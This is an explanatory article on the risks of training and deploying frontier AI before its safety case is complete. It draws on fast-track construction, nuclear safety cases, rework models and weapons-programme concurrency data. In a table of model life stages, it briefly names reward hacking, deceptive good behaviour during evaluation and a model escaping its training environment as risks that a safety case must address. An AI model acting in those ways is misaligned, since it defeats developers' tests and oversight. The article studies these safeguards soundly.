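# Risks of scaling and deploying AI before the safety case is finished

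## What are overlapping construction and a safety case?

Overlap means starting a later stage of work before finishing the earlier stage it depends on. Builders do this when they pour foundations while architects are still drawing the upper floors, and arms manufacturers do it when they deliver aircraft while test pilots are still finding faults in the prototypes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when they train a model, use it in their own work or release it to the public before finishing testing it and guarding against its misuse.

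A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The idea comes from British nuclear regulation of the 1960s. Since about 2024, researchers, the British government and some AI companies have been trying to adapt it to AI.

### Building while the design is still open

Suppose a town needs a four-storey school. The town is the sponsor, the body that pays for a project and decides when it starts. On a traditional contract, building starts only after the architect and the structural engineer have completed the drawings and contractors have quoted a price. Designing Buildings' *Fast track construction*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for the British building trade, says this approach lets the sponsor fix the price and should mean few large changes later, but the project may be slow.

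Now suppose the school must open on the first day of the autumn term. The engineer estimates that the finished building, with its furniture and pupils, will weigh 4,000 tonnes. She lays out 100 piles (concrete columns sunk into the ground). Each can safely carry 45 tonnes, for a total of 4,500 tonnes. The contractor pours them in March, while the architect is still working on the top two floors. The construction industry calls this fast-tracking. Designers freeze one element at a time, and builders construct the frozen elements while the designers work on the rest.

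If the upper floors match the engineer's expectations, the town saves several months. But the piles are already in place, and the engineer had to guess the weight of floors that nobody has designed. In June the town asks for a library on the top floor, and the loaded shelves and stronger beams add 600 tonnes. The building would then weigh 4,600 tonnes, but the foundations can carry only 4,500. The town can drop the library, pay the architect to redesign the upper floors with lighter materials, or pay the contractor to break through the new floor slab and sink more piles under the half-built school.

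Both paid remedies are rework, which is work that people redo because it was wrong or because something it relied on changed. The engineer made no mistake, since her piles carry the load she designed them for. If the contractor had waited until June, supporting the library would have meant adding some piles to a drawing. The amount of rework depends partly on how early the later stage starts and how much the earlier one changes after that.

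Fast-tracking has other drawbacks even when the design doesn't change. Doing the same tasks in less time takes more people and equipment, and the sponsor commits to the project before knowing its full price. Work may also begin before the authorities have approved the whole design. Designing Buildings recommends the technique only to experienced sponsors with experienced teams, and describes it as best suited to standard buildings with repetitive parts. This is trade advice rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the school example, because an engineer who has built twenty identical schools has a much better idea of what the top floor will weigh.

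The defence industry calls overlap "concurrency", which means producing a weapon while still developing and testing it. If a test reveals a weak wing joint after the factory has delivered fifty aircraft, all fifty need repair. The stakes are also high on megaprojects, which by convention are projects that cost a billion dollars or more, such as dams, railways and power stations. Years of later work on them can depend on one early decision.

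### What a safety case contains

The town's building inspector wants to know why she should believe the foundations will hold. The engineer's claim is that the piles will safely carry the finished school. Her argument is that the school will weigh less than the piles can bear. Her evidence consists of load tests on the piles, soil samples, and the drawings she uses to calculate the building's weight.

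In March the drawings of the top two floors do not exist, so the engineer can only estimate the building's final weight. Even excellent load tests show only how much weight can be supported. The contractor is pouring concrete while the engineer's safety case still has a gap.

British nuclear inspectors use the same three parts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false, evidence as a set of facts, and an argument as the explanation of why those facts support the claim. The regulator says this structure makes weaknesses visible as missing or insufficient claims, arguments or evidence, but warns that an elaborate structure can give a false impression of rigour.

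Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add two features that separate a safety case from an ordinary test report. First, the developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until convinced otherwise. Second, the claim must concern an outcome. "We followed the standard" and "we ran the best available tests" describe procedure, so a developer who offers them still has to explain why they make the system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues also require the case to state its scope, the conditions under which it holds. For example, an engineer's case for using a building as a school would not cover using it as a warehouse.

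The safety case grew out of a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in the north of England. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which it revised in 1965. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the British safety case to the licensing scheme these laws created. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only the state's Atomic Energy Authority could install or operate a reactor without a licence, and the minister could attach conditions on design, construction and operation. Construction could still begin before the design was settled. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, inspectors stopped construction at Hartlepool in the early 1970s over the design of the boilers, the redesign took nearly 18 months, and the episode led to safety reports before construction. Offshore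 oil, the railways and the armed forces took up safety cases in the following decades.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant to have a valid safety case at every stage from early design to decommissioning, and expects the case's content to change along the way. At the concept stage, it is mostly a statement of intentions and principles. By the time the plant operates, the case needs far more analysis and evidence, and the operator must revise it as equipment fails, engineers modify the plant or knowledge improves. An early case can therefore be thin without being defective, as long as the next stage doesn't depend on the missing part. For example, the contractor can clear the school's site without the missing drawings but needs them to pour the piles.

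There is little proof that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Airliner certification does not require them, yet airliners have an extremely low accident rate. An unfinished case is thus useful as a record of what its developer cannot yet justify, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is.

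### The stages of a frontier model's life

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Engineers divide the life of a model into stages in various ways. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps, from defining the problem to decommissioning. Five stages are enough to follow the safety questions: pretraining, reinforcement learning, evaluation, internal deployment and release.

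Internal deployment, the least familiar of them, is a lab's own use of a model for real work, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes labs whose staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with access that no customer receives, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The work can include generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) classes all three as privileged tasks because they shape the developer's later systems. A fault in an internally deployed model can pass to its successor even if the public has used neither.

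Nuclear regulators set out what a safety case must establish at each stage. Before construction, the operator must provide enough analysis to show that the plant can run safely. Before commissioning with radioactive material, it must show that the plant as built meets the safety criteria and that the commissioning work is itself safe. The table adapts this approach to AI, and no regulator has issued the adapted version as a standard.

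| Stage | What the lab does | What the safety case would have to show before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a large network to predict text and other data | The lab has forecast which dangerous abilities may appear, can protect the model from theft, and has decided what findings would make it stop |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt tasks and rewards the results it wants | The rewards do not favour cheating or deception, and a model that acts in unexpected ways cannot get out of the training environment |
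| Evaluation | Tests what the model can do and how it behaves | The tests can bring out abilities that the model has, can detect good behaviour put on for the test, and are safe to run |
| Internal deployment | Puts the model to real work inside the company | The model is safe with the access and the safeguards it will have there, which may differ from those in the public version |
| Release | Gives customers or the public access | The safeguards withstand deliberate misuse by many people, and the lab can detect failures and respond; if people can download the model, it must be safe even after they strip the safeguards out |

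Evaluation appears in the middle of the table, but testing a half-trained model can also inform the decision to continue training it. A safety case can inform training decisions too. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case for "a particular training or deployment context", and Buhl and colleagues say a lab could use one to decide whether to begin a training run.

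Most work on AI safety cases has still concentrated on the end of the sequence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for treating the safety case as something to write once a model exists. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a record of test flights without a crash would not be enough to show this. They also object to splitting the argument into separate pieces, such as a stand-alone case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, accepts either separate or combined documents, provided that each stage builds on the last. The rows of the table can be read as points that one continuing argument has to reach by a certain time.

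### Three kinds of gap

The risk of training or releasing a model while its safety case still has gaps depends a good deal on what is missing, which may be a test nobody has run, a safeguard nobody has built, or an argument nobody has made.

When a test is missing, the lab does not know whether, for example, its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, just as a contractor who has not loaded a foundation pile does not know whether it will sink. The result might be reassuring, but until someone runs the test, the lab is relying on a guess that becomes harder to correct as people use the model for more things.

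A missing safeguard is different, because the lab may already know about the danger. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance or harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as filters, monitoring, security and training in good conduct. Suppose tests show that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, but the filter for such requests is not ready. More testing will not help much, so the lab has to finish the filter, restrict who can use the model, or accept the risk.

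Safeguards can be missing even when the paperwork is complete. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recounted its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The manufacturer had spent four years on a safety case, and officials had signed it off during a slide presentation with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still open or without proper mitigation. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system, and the safety case did not address its absence.

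A missing argument is the hardest gap to notice because it can remain after a lab has run every test on its list. Even if the model scores below the lab's danger threshold on all of them, someone still has to explain why the threshold is in the right place, why the tests would have caught the dangerous ability, and why a laboratory score is evidence of how the model will behave with millions of users. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a published template for AI safety cases, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them.

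Finding such faults takes a reader who is looking for them. The AI Security Institute proposes a process in which a writer drafts the safety case and a red team has the job of attacking it. The red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

The three gaps also differ in what it takes to close them. A lab can usually schedule a test and can often estimate how long a filter will take to build, but an argument may depend on science that does not exist yet. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and that doing so would need substantial research into new techniques. The town that waits until June will have its drawings, but a lab that postpones a release by three months may still have no better argument.

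## How does starting early create rework?

The town's school ran into trouble because its design settled late and its piles were costly to change. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) built a general model of overlap from these two factors. They set out the conditions under which different kinds of overlap make sense, whereas common advice to manufacturers at the time was to overlap tasks as much as possible. They tried the model on the development of electronic pagers and car doors.

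### Evolution and sensitivity

Engineers call the earlier task "upstream" and the later one "downstream". At the school, drawing the top floors is upstream and sinking the piles is downstream. The model treats upstream information as a range that narrows, as Khoueiry, Srour and Yassine explain in *Assessment of Evolution and Sensitivity in Construction Projects* (2012). In March the engineer might say that the school will weigh between 3,800 and 4,700 tonnes. The range shrinks as the architect draws more of the building, and in June it narrows to a single figure, 4,600 tonnes.

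Krishnan and colleagues call this narrowing "evolution". It is fast if the range narrows early and slow if the range stays wide until the upstream task is nearly over. "Sensitivity" is how much downstream rework an upstream change of a given size causes. An extra 600 tonnes requires breaking through a floor slab to add piles, while a new colour for the classrooms requires a few days of repainting.

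Information can evolve more slowly than an outsider would expect. The project engineer of a 26-storey residential tower in Lebanon told Khoueiry and colleagues that the information in the detailed drawings for its mechanical services was only 30% mature after two-thirds of the drawing time. This was because nobody could fix the routes of the pipes and ducts until all the trades had coordinated their plans.

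Evolution can be fast or slow and sensitivity can be high or low, which makes four combinations. In *An Activity Overlapping Algorithm for Construction*, Lee, Molenaar and colleagues (2006) used their own informal judgement to sort the tasks of a small bridge project into these combinations, with the speed of physical work in place of evolution. Their sorting gives an example of each combination.

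Overlapping two tasks works best when the first has fast evolution and the second has low sensitivity. For example, a supplier makes and delivers steel reinforcing bars while a crew sets up the moulds and bars for the first abutment, the block that supports one end of a bridge. Most of the bars are ready early (fast evolution), and the crew loses little if the rest arrive late (low sensitivity).

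When evolution is fast but sensitivity is high, a short wait can prevent a lot of rework. The drawings settle quickly, but a bar that the supplier cuts to an outdated drawing may be scrap. It makes sense to freeze the drawings once they are nearly complete, and then start cutting.

When an earlier task's output takes a long time to settle (slow evolution) but changes to it cause little rework in the next task (low sensitivity), the next task can start early and make many small corrections. For example, painters can follow the crew that strips the moulds from the bridge deck. They will have to stop and start, and may repaint some patches, but the extra paint is cheap.

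Slow evolution with high sensitivity is the combination to avoid. Lee and colleagues place fixing the steel bars and pouring the concrete in this category, since workers would have to break out any concrete they had poured around misplaced bars. The school's piles also belong in it, because their load depends on the floors that the architect draws last and they are among the hardest parts of the building to alter.

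A sponsor can sometimes pay to avoid this last combination. If the engineer sinks 105 piles instead of 100, they can carry 4,725 tonnes, which covers her whole range. The town pays for five piles it may not need, but can then add the library without touching the foundations. Communication also reduces the harm done by rework, according to an analytical model of two overlapped tasks in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998).

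This depends on estimating evolution and sensitivity correctly, and people on the same project can disagree. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, asked four people at an American semiconductor firm how much design work could go ahead on partial specifications. The marketing representative and the product architect, who worked upstream, thought the designers could start quite early. The design manager and a designer thought designers needed most of the specifications first. Such differences had led to conflict and delay on earlier projects. A sponsor who consults only the upstream team may therefore start too soon.

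The model also assumes that the final value lies within the first range. If the contractor finds an old mine shaft under the school, no range of building weights would have prepared the engineer for it.

### Work that counts as finished

Rework comes from information that the downstream team knows is provisional, and also from tasks that everyone believes are complete. Kenneth Cooper, a consultant who built computer simulations of large projects, focused on these tasks in *The rework cycle* (1993). A conventional plan has a pool of work to be done and a pool of finished work, and staff move tasks from one to the other. Cooper added a pool between them called "undiscovered rework", for tasks with errors that nobody has noticed and that progress reports therefore count as done.

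Suppose the school needs 100 drawings and the architect gets 80% of them right. Cooper would call this a "quality" of 0.8. After the first pass the report shows 100 finished drawings, but only 80 are sound. When someone finds the other 20, the architect redoes them at the same quality, which leaves 4 flawed. She redoes those, and so on, for a total of 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + ... = 125 drawings. In general, a team with quality *q* does 1/*q* times the planned work. Cooper pointed out in a March 1993 follow-up article, also called *The Rework Cycle*, that a quality of 0.2 means doing the equivalent of the whole job five times.

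This sum includes only the drawings, and the larger cost often falls on work that depended on them. Li and Taylor (2011), in *The Impact of Design Rework on Construction Project Performance*, give the example of an engineer who chooses the wrong size of storm-sewer pipe for a new road. If a checker notices at the design stage, the engineer corrects a drawing, but if nobody notices until the road is paved, the contractor has to demolish sound pavement to reach the pipes and prop up the sides of the trench, which the original job didn't require.

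According to Cooper, most errors come to light through later work or testing, sometimes months or years after someone made them. In the meantime, other teams build on the error, and their work then needs redoing too. Cooper argued that an error causes more rework when managers schedule tasks more tightly and run more of them in parallel. A contractor who waits for complete drawings can still inherit a mistake, but the designers have had longer to find it and the contractor has built less on top of it.

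Overlap can also weaken the search for errors. Ford and Sterman interviewed engineers at a large manufacturer whose official development process called for compressed, overlapping schedules. Some described putting early prototype parts into later prototypes to save time. Others had postponed or cut back their failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic review of how a part could fail and what would follow. One expected to do the analysis for the second prototype but not the first, saying, "We just don't have time to do it." Ford and Sterman report seeing this pattern repeatedly in their fieldwork.

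Li and Taylor point out that under a traditional contract the designer pays to find errors during design, while the cost of missing them arises during construction, so the designer can make more money by checking less. In their simulation, starting construction earlier raised the total cost of the project, but the strongest influences were how often designers and builders made errors and how many design errors the checkers caught. A sponsor who has to start early therefore has good reason to spend more on checking.

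One of Cooper's clients used to nearly finish its products before testing the integrated prototype, and it kept missing its announced release dates. After Cooper's analysis, the firm tested much more and much earlier. Testing costs rose, but by his account total time and cost fell significantly. Cooper was describing his own consultancy's success, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

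### The 90% syndrome

Undiscovered rework makes a project look further along than it is. Ford and Sterman describe a "90% syndrome", in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after roughly twice the planned time. They say it is common in software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors.

Their first example is a chip project they call Rattlesnake. Managers scheduled 34 weeks, with each stage leading to the next and no time to repeat any. At the original deadline, the team appeared to have finished 79% of the work. Tests of the prototype then revealed major problems, and the designers had to revise the chip. Tests of the second prototype revealed more problems, and the team finished in week 81.

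On another chip, called Python, the team kept close to its schedule for 20 weeks, and the project was 73% complete at the 39-week deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9%, and the project ended in week 69. The firm had trained its staff well in methods for overlapping work, and the team used all the main ones. Experienced managers expected some rework, but senior management wanted ambitious targets, so the plan assumed little or none.

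Cooper calculated that under typical conditions an honest manager could report 90% progress when the true figure was 75% or 80%. Reported progress can barely change while people find and fix old errors. One of his clients had 1,000 people developing a new system and thought the work was between two-thirds and three-quarters done. A year later, reported progress was still near 70%, but Cooper estimated that real progress had risen from about 30% to 60%.

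In a companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), Ford and Sterman simulated a project whose engineers hid known errors from managers and colleagues. The concealment worsened the 90% syndrome and disproportionately harmed both schedule and quality.

The syndrome makes it hard for a sponsor to decide how much to overlap the work. Later work is best held back while errors in the earlier work remain undiscovered, but that is also when progress reports look most encouraging. In the worst of Cooper's simulated cases, the project seemed nearly finished when the team had done only 30% of the work.

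### How much overlap pays

Ford and Sterman also used their simulation of Python to test different amounts of overlap. Raising the overlap by 50% shortened the project by 22%. Raising it by another 50% shortened the project by only another 6%, and further increases saved almost no more time.

Surprisingly, the first increase in overlap also reduced the total amount of work. In the base case, the simulated team did 1.55 times as much work as it would have if every task had been right the first time. With 50% more overlap, the figure fell to 1.27. Ford and Sterman attribute this drop to the team finding flaws later, because a flaw then passes through more stages before anyone sends it back. But the share of the work that reached the customer with uncorrected errors rose from 5% to 6.7%. That rise in errors depends partly on their assumption, based on interviews, that people catch fewer errors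 as overlap increases.

A simple formula shows how the gains from overlapping design and building can run out and then reverse. The example is illustrative and does not come from a real project. Suppose a sponsor starts building *w* months before the design is finished. This saves *w* months, but rework adds back *kw*² months, where *k* reflects how time-consuming rework is on this project. The net saving is *w* − *kw*² months.

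Builders who start earlier do more work before the design is finished, and they do it with less reliable information. If the amount of this early work and the chance that each piece is wrong both grow in proportion to *w*, the expected rework grows with *w*².

With *k* = 0.05, the best overlap is 10 months. The sponsor saves 10 months, loses 5 to rework, and finishes 5 months early. The tenth month of overlap adds 0.95 months of rework, slightly less than the month it saves, but the eleventh adds 1.05. At 20 months of overlap, rework cancels the saving. If late discovery doubles *k* to 0.1, the best overlap falls to 5 months, which saves 2.5 months after rework, and rework cancels the saving at 10 months.

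| Months of overlap | Rework in months, *k* = 0.05 | Net saving in months, *k* = 0.05 | Rework in months, *k* = 0.1 | Net saving in months, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | −20 |

At either value of *k*, some overlap saves time, but too much creates enough rework to cancel the saving. The sponsor has to choose before knowing which value is right. If it plans for 10 months of overlap and *k* turns out to be 0.1, it saves nothing. Planning for 5 months instead would save 2.5 months more in that case, but 1.25 months less if *k* turns out to be the lower value. When the two values are equally likely, the best overlap is a little under 7 months. Uncertainty about *k* is therefore a reason to overlap less than the sponsor's optimistic estimate suggests.

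The bridge gives a rough check on the shape of the curve. The bars and the first abutment would take 19 days in sequence. Lee and colleagues estimated that overlapping them by 2 days would save 1.5 days and add 11% to the cost, while overlapping them by 3 days would save about 1.65 days and add 20%. Rework would thus grow from 0.5 days to about 1.35, slightly faster than the square of the overlap. These estimates cover one pair of tasks that suits overlap unusually well. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, by contrast, the time saved levelled off without reversing.

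Real projects contain many overlaps at once. In *Model of Trade-Off between Overlapping and Rework of Design Activities*, Dehghan and Ruwanpura (2013) model this larger problem using interviews and focus groups with experts. Like Lee and colleagues, they weigh time against cost, but they also include two effects that a formula for a single pair of tasks cannot show.

An overlap that looks safe for each pair of tasks can still be too risky for the whole chain, because of two effects. A "multi-predecessor effect" occurs when a task depends on several earlier ones. The school's piles depend on both the drawings of the top floors and the soil survey. If each has a 20% chance of changing after the contractor starts, and the two are unrelated, the chance of at least one change is 36%. A "cascade effect" occurs when several overlaps run at the same time. If the engineer has to redesign the beams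 because of the library, a steel supplier who has already started on the old beams must begin again, and so must anyone who has started work based on the supplier's dimensions.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures everything in months, but rework also costs money. According to Kalach, Abdul-Malak and Srour (2021), in *Design information release under alternative design-construction modes*, standard contracts from the American Institute of Architects list the cost of redesigning and rebuilding parts of the work among the risks of fast-tracking. A sponsor can finish early and still spend more on rework than the time saved was worth. The smooth curve is also a simplification, because one bad discovery can undo a year's work at once. Finally, the formula leaves out anything the builders learn by starting early.

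The formula's most serious omission is harm to third parties. It includes only the sponsor's time, so a flaw that nobody finds doesn't reduce the calculated saving. If the town stops inspecting the piles, its rework falls and its net saving appears to grow, even if the school later cracks with children inside. In Ford and Sterman's simulation, the schedule similarly improved while more errors reached the customer.

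This can distort the decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *k* = 0.05 and that each month of overlap also exposes pupils and neighbours to risks as bad as 0.4 months of delay. The town still prefers 10 months of overlap, because it saves 5 months and bears none of the 4 months' worth of harm. Counting everyone, the net benefit is only 1 month. Six months of overlap would be better overall, with a net benefit of 1.8 months, because the town would save 4.2 months and the others would lose 2.4.

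Even this correction allows savings elsewhere to cancel out harm. Rework cannot undo a death, and the people at risk may have had no say in the schedule, whether they are pupils in the school, passengers in an aircraft, or strangers whom someone attacks with the help of an AI model. For such harms, the sponsor needs a limit on acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the time that starting early could save.

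## How much cost and delay does overlap cause?

Published estimates of the cost of rework in construction range from less than 1% to 20% of a project's value. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about what to count. Few of the studies compare projects that overlapped design and construction with projects that did not. Research on weapons programmes does, but the main statistical study covers only 14.

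### What counts as rework

One of the highest averages for rework comes from fast-tracked projects. The Construction Industry Institute's *Costs of Quality Deviations in Design and Construction* (1987) examined nine industrial projects that each cost at least $5 million. Rework averaged 12.4% of the total cost, including redesign, repair and replacement regardless of who was to blame. Changes, errors and omissions in the design accounted for 79% of the rework cost, and builders' mistakes accounted for 17%.

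Love, Smith and colleagues (2018) found a figure about thirty times smaller in *The Costs of Rework*. They studied an Australian contractor's records of 19,605 rework incidents on 346 projects between 2009 and 2015. On the 98 projects with complete cost data, rework cost an average of 0.39% of the original contract value. The contractor counted only its own spending on bringing faulty work up to the required standard, so the total excludes changes the client had approved.

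The two definitions can give very different figures for the town's school. Suppose the contract is worth £20 million. The contractor spends £80,000 fixing some badly hung doors, and the new library costs the town another £2 million for redesign, extra piles and a broken floor slab. Rework is 0.4% of the contract by the Australian contractor's definition and 10.4% by the Institute's.

Love and colleagues call the narrow measure "construction rework" and the wide one "project rework". Neither isolates the cost of overlap. The narrow measure leaves out most of the rework that overlap creates, because that rework usually starts with a design change. The wide measure includes changes that would have cost money on any schedule, such as a sponsor's decision to move a wall after the building is up.

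Other averages fall between these two. Hwang (2006), in *Quantitative Analysis of Magnitude of Rework*, used 359 projects from the Institute's database and found that direct rework made up 4.5% of construction costs on projects reported by sponsors and 2.5% on those reported by contractors. These figures include rework caused by sponsors' changes and design errors. Hwang and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring the Impact of Rework on Construction Cost Performance*, explain that the database held 1,057 projects, but about two-thirds lacked the figures needed for the calculation. Companies that track their rework may well have less of it than those that don't.

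Observers on site avoid some of the problems of company records. In *Defects and defect costs in construction*, Josephson (1998) reports that researchers monitoring seven Swedish building projects during construction recorded 2,879 defects. Correcting them cost 4.4% of the production cost and took 7% of the working time.

Company records can understate the cost of rework. *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), a summary from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes a newer study by Peter Love in which a contractor's quality managers checked what rework had cost. They found that it had been underreported by 300%. The corrected average was still only 0.38% of contract value, with a maximum of 3.67%. The managers thought repairs after completion cost about as much again, which would bring the average to 0.76%, but they had no data on those repairs.

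Most of these figures also leave out indirect costs, such as the wages of a crew that waits while another crew breaks out concrete. In *Influence of Project Type and Procurement Method on Rework Costs* (2002), Love surveyed 161 Australian projects and found that rework cost an average of 12% of contract value, with 6.4 percentage points in direct costs and 5.6 in indirect costs. The Institute's 12.4% is close to this total only by coincidence, since it includes no indirect costs.

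The Institute itself overgeneralized its result. A 1989 summary of the same research applied the 12% to the whole $140 billion American construction industry and concluded that the industry was wasting more than $17 billion a year. But the 12% came from nine fast-tracked industrial projects, which cannot support a claim about houses, offices and roads.

The cost also falls unevenly, which averages don't show. In the Australian contractor's records, 88 of the 19,605 incidents accounted for 34% of the cost. The median project lost only 0.05% of its contract value to rework, while the mean was 0.39%. Even so, rework reduced the contractor's profit by 28% over the period, because builders work on thin margins.

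### Fast-tracked and sequential projects compared

The National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991) compares the 12% for fast-tracked projects with cost growth in federal construction, where agencies generally finish the design before they sign a building contract. Costs on Army and Navy projects grew by an average of about 6%. These figures don't show that fast-tracking doubles the waste, because the 12% is rework as a share of the project's total cost, while the 6% is the excess over the original estimate. If a sponsor budgets for rework, even a lot of it need not cause cost growth, and adding a car park causes cost growth without any rework.

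Several studies compare types of contract instead. Under a design-build contract, one firm designs and builds, which makes it easier to start building early than under a traditional contract. Love's survey found no difference in rework between contract types, and Love and colleagues found none in the Australian contractor's records. In Hwang and colleagues' study, rework on contractor-reported projects averaged 2.2% where the contractor also did the design and 3.0% where it only built, but the difference was not statistically significant.

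*Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* (Molenaar and Franz, 2018) compared 212 American building projects from the previous ten years. According to the Construction Industry Institute's summary, cost growth was 3.8% lower under design-build than under traditional contracts. *Time and cost performance of design build projects* notes that earlier comparisons had also generally favoured design-build, though most used small samples.

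These results suggest that building early doesn't always carry a heavy penalty, but the type of contract is a poor measure of overlap. A design-build firm can finish its drawings before it starts construction. When it overlaps the two, its designers and builders work for the same employer and can warn each other of changes. The benefit of working together may therefore mask the penalty for starting early.

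The Construction Industry Institute's *Best Practices for Design in Fast-Track Projects* (2008) describes fast-tracking as standard procedure for industrial construction, so heavy industry may have few sequential projects left to compare with fast-tracked ones.

Fazio, Moselhi and colleagues (1988), in *Fast-tracking of construction projects*, followed a $100 million industrial plant in the United States. The plan allowed 14 months for design and 21 for construction, overlapping so that the whole project would take 27 months. It took almost 38 months, 40% longer than planned. While contractors prepared bids for the structural steel, the engineers added 190 drawings and revised another 109.

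The planned design and construction would have taken 35 months if done one after the other, so the fast-tracked plant finished nearly three months later than a sequential plant would have if it had kept to its timetable. But a sequential plant might not have kept to its timetable. Fazio and colleagues warn against comparing a fast-tracked project with an imaginary sequential one, because doing so means assuming that each task would take the same time either way and ignoring the extra coordination that overlap requires. The plant was also already known to be in difficulty, and several contractors had made claims.

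Some of the highest estimates come from the weakest evidence. *Reducing CRR in Fast-Track Projects Through BIM* (Abdelbary, Edkins and Dorra, 2020) surveyed 51 Egyptian construction professionals with experience of fast-track projects. On average, they estimated that rework caused by clients had raised costs by 22% and lengthened schedules by 23%. These figures are based on recollection, and the survey did not compare them with figures from sequential projects.

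### Fourteen weapons programmes

The best-known statistical study of overlap is *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), which the Congressional Budget Office published at the request of a congressional committee. It covers 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces.

Before full production, the armed forces test early production models under realistic conditions, which the Pentagon calls initial operational testing. Glass defined concurrency as the share of that testing period that falls after the Pentagon authorises production, to gauge how much was still unknown about a system when production began. If testing lasts 20 months and authorisation comes after 5, concurrency is 75%. Glass would have preferred to count the tests themselves, but the records were incomplete.

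Cost growth is the current cost of each weapon as a percentage of the original estimate, adjusted for changes in the number ordered and in economic assumptions, so 200% means the cost doubled. Delay is the slip in the date when the first unit could use the weapon, as a percentage of the time originally planned from the start of full-scale development to that date.

| Programme | Concurrency (%) | Delay (% of planned time) | Unit cost (% of plan) |
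|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon missile | 100 | 69 | 228 |
| Patriot missile | 83 | 24 | 256 |
| CH-47 helicopter | 67 | 22 | 141 |
| Copperhead shell | 67 | 84 | 527 |
| **High group average** | **79** | **50** | **288** |
| Bradley fighting vehicle | 55 | 120 | 389 |
| Maverick missile | 50 | 100 | 249 |
| UH-60 helicopter | 50 | 1 | 232 |
| M1 tank | 39 | 6 | 176 |
| Phalanx gun | 33 | 126 | 118 |
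| **Medium group average** | **45** | **71** | **233** |
| Hellfire missile | 32 | 47 | 172 |
| Stinger missile | 25 | 69 | 300 |
| SH-60 helicopter | 19 | 0 | 174 |
| CH-53 helicopter | 0 | 139 | 133 |
| F/A-18 aircraft | 0 | 38 | 185 |
| **Low group average** | **15** | **59** | **193** |

The group averages suggest that more concurrency goes with more cost growth, but the relationship is weak. The correlation is 0.38, so concurrency accounts for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. It accounts for only 1% or 2% of the variation in delay.

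The averages fall in order from 288% to 233% to 193% only because of the Copperhead, a guided artillery shell that cost 527% of its planned price. Without it, the high group averages 208%, which is below the medium group's 233%. The correlation falls only to 0.33 when the Copperhead is excluded, partly because the two programmes with no concurrency had fairly modest cost growth.

The relationship is loose, but the effect could still be large. In a straight-line fit to the table, unit cost rises by about 15 percentage points for every 10 points of concurrency. However, 14 programmes are too few to estimate that slope precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 37, so the data are consistent with both no effect on unit cost and a very large increase.

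Glass gives the correlation between concurrency and delay as 0.12, but the figures in the table produce −0.12, which means the more concurrent programmes tended to slip slightly less against their plans. This correlation is far too weak to count in favour of concurrency. The study also measures delay against each programme's own plan, so it doesn't show which programmes delivered sooner. For example, a concurrent programme planned for 60 months that slips by 50% delivers its weapon after 90 months, ten months sooner than a sequential programme that was planned for 100 months and runs exactly on time.

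The sample includes only weapons that reached the armed forces, so it leaves out the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, whose highly concurrent programme was cancelled after the Army had bought 146 of the guns. Leaving out such failures probably makes concurrency look cheaper than it was. But the cost figures also include some later improvements to the weapons, so part of the cost growth had nothing to do with faults.

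In an earlier review in 1977, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, looked at 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and found no correlation between concurrency and success in meeting cost, schedule or performance goals. The board did not publish detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not compare the two sets of results.

The five programmes in the low-concurrency group did most or all of their operational testing before production, but their weapons still cost nearly twice the original estimate on average. Most of what drives up the cost of weapons was therefore present even in programmes with little concurrency.

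### The F-35

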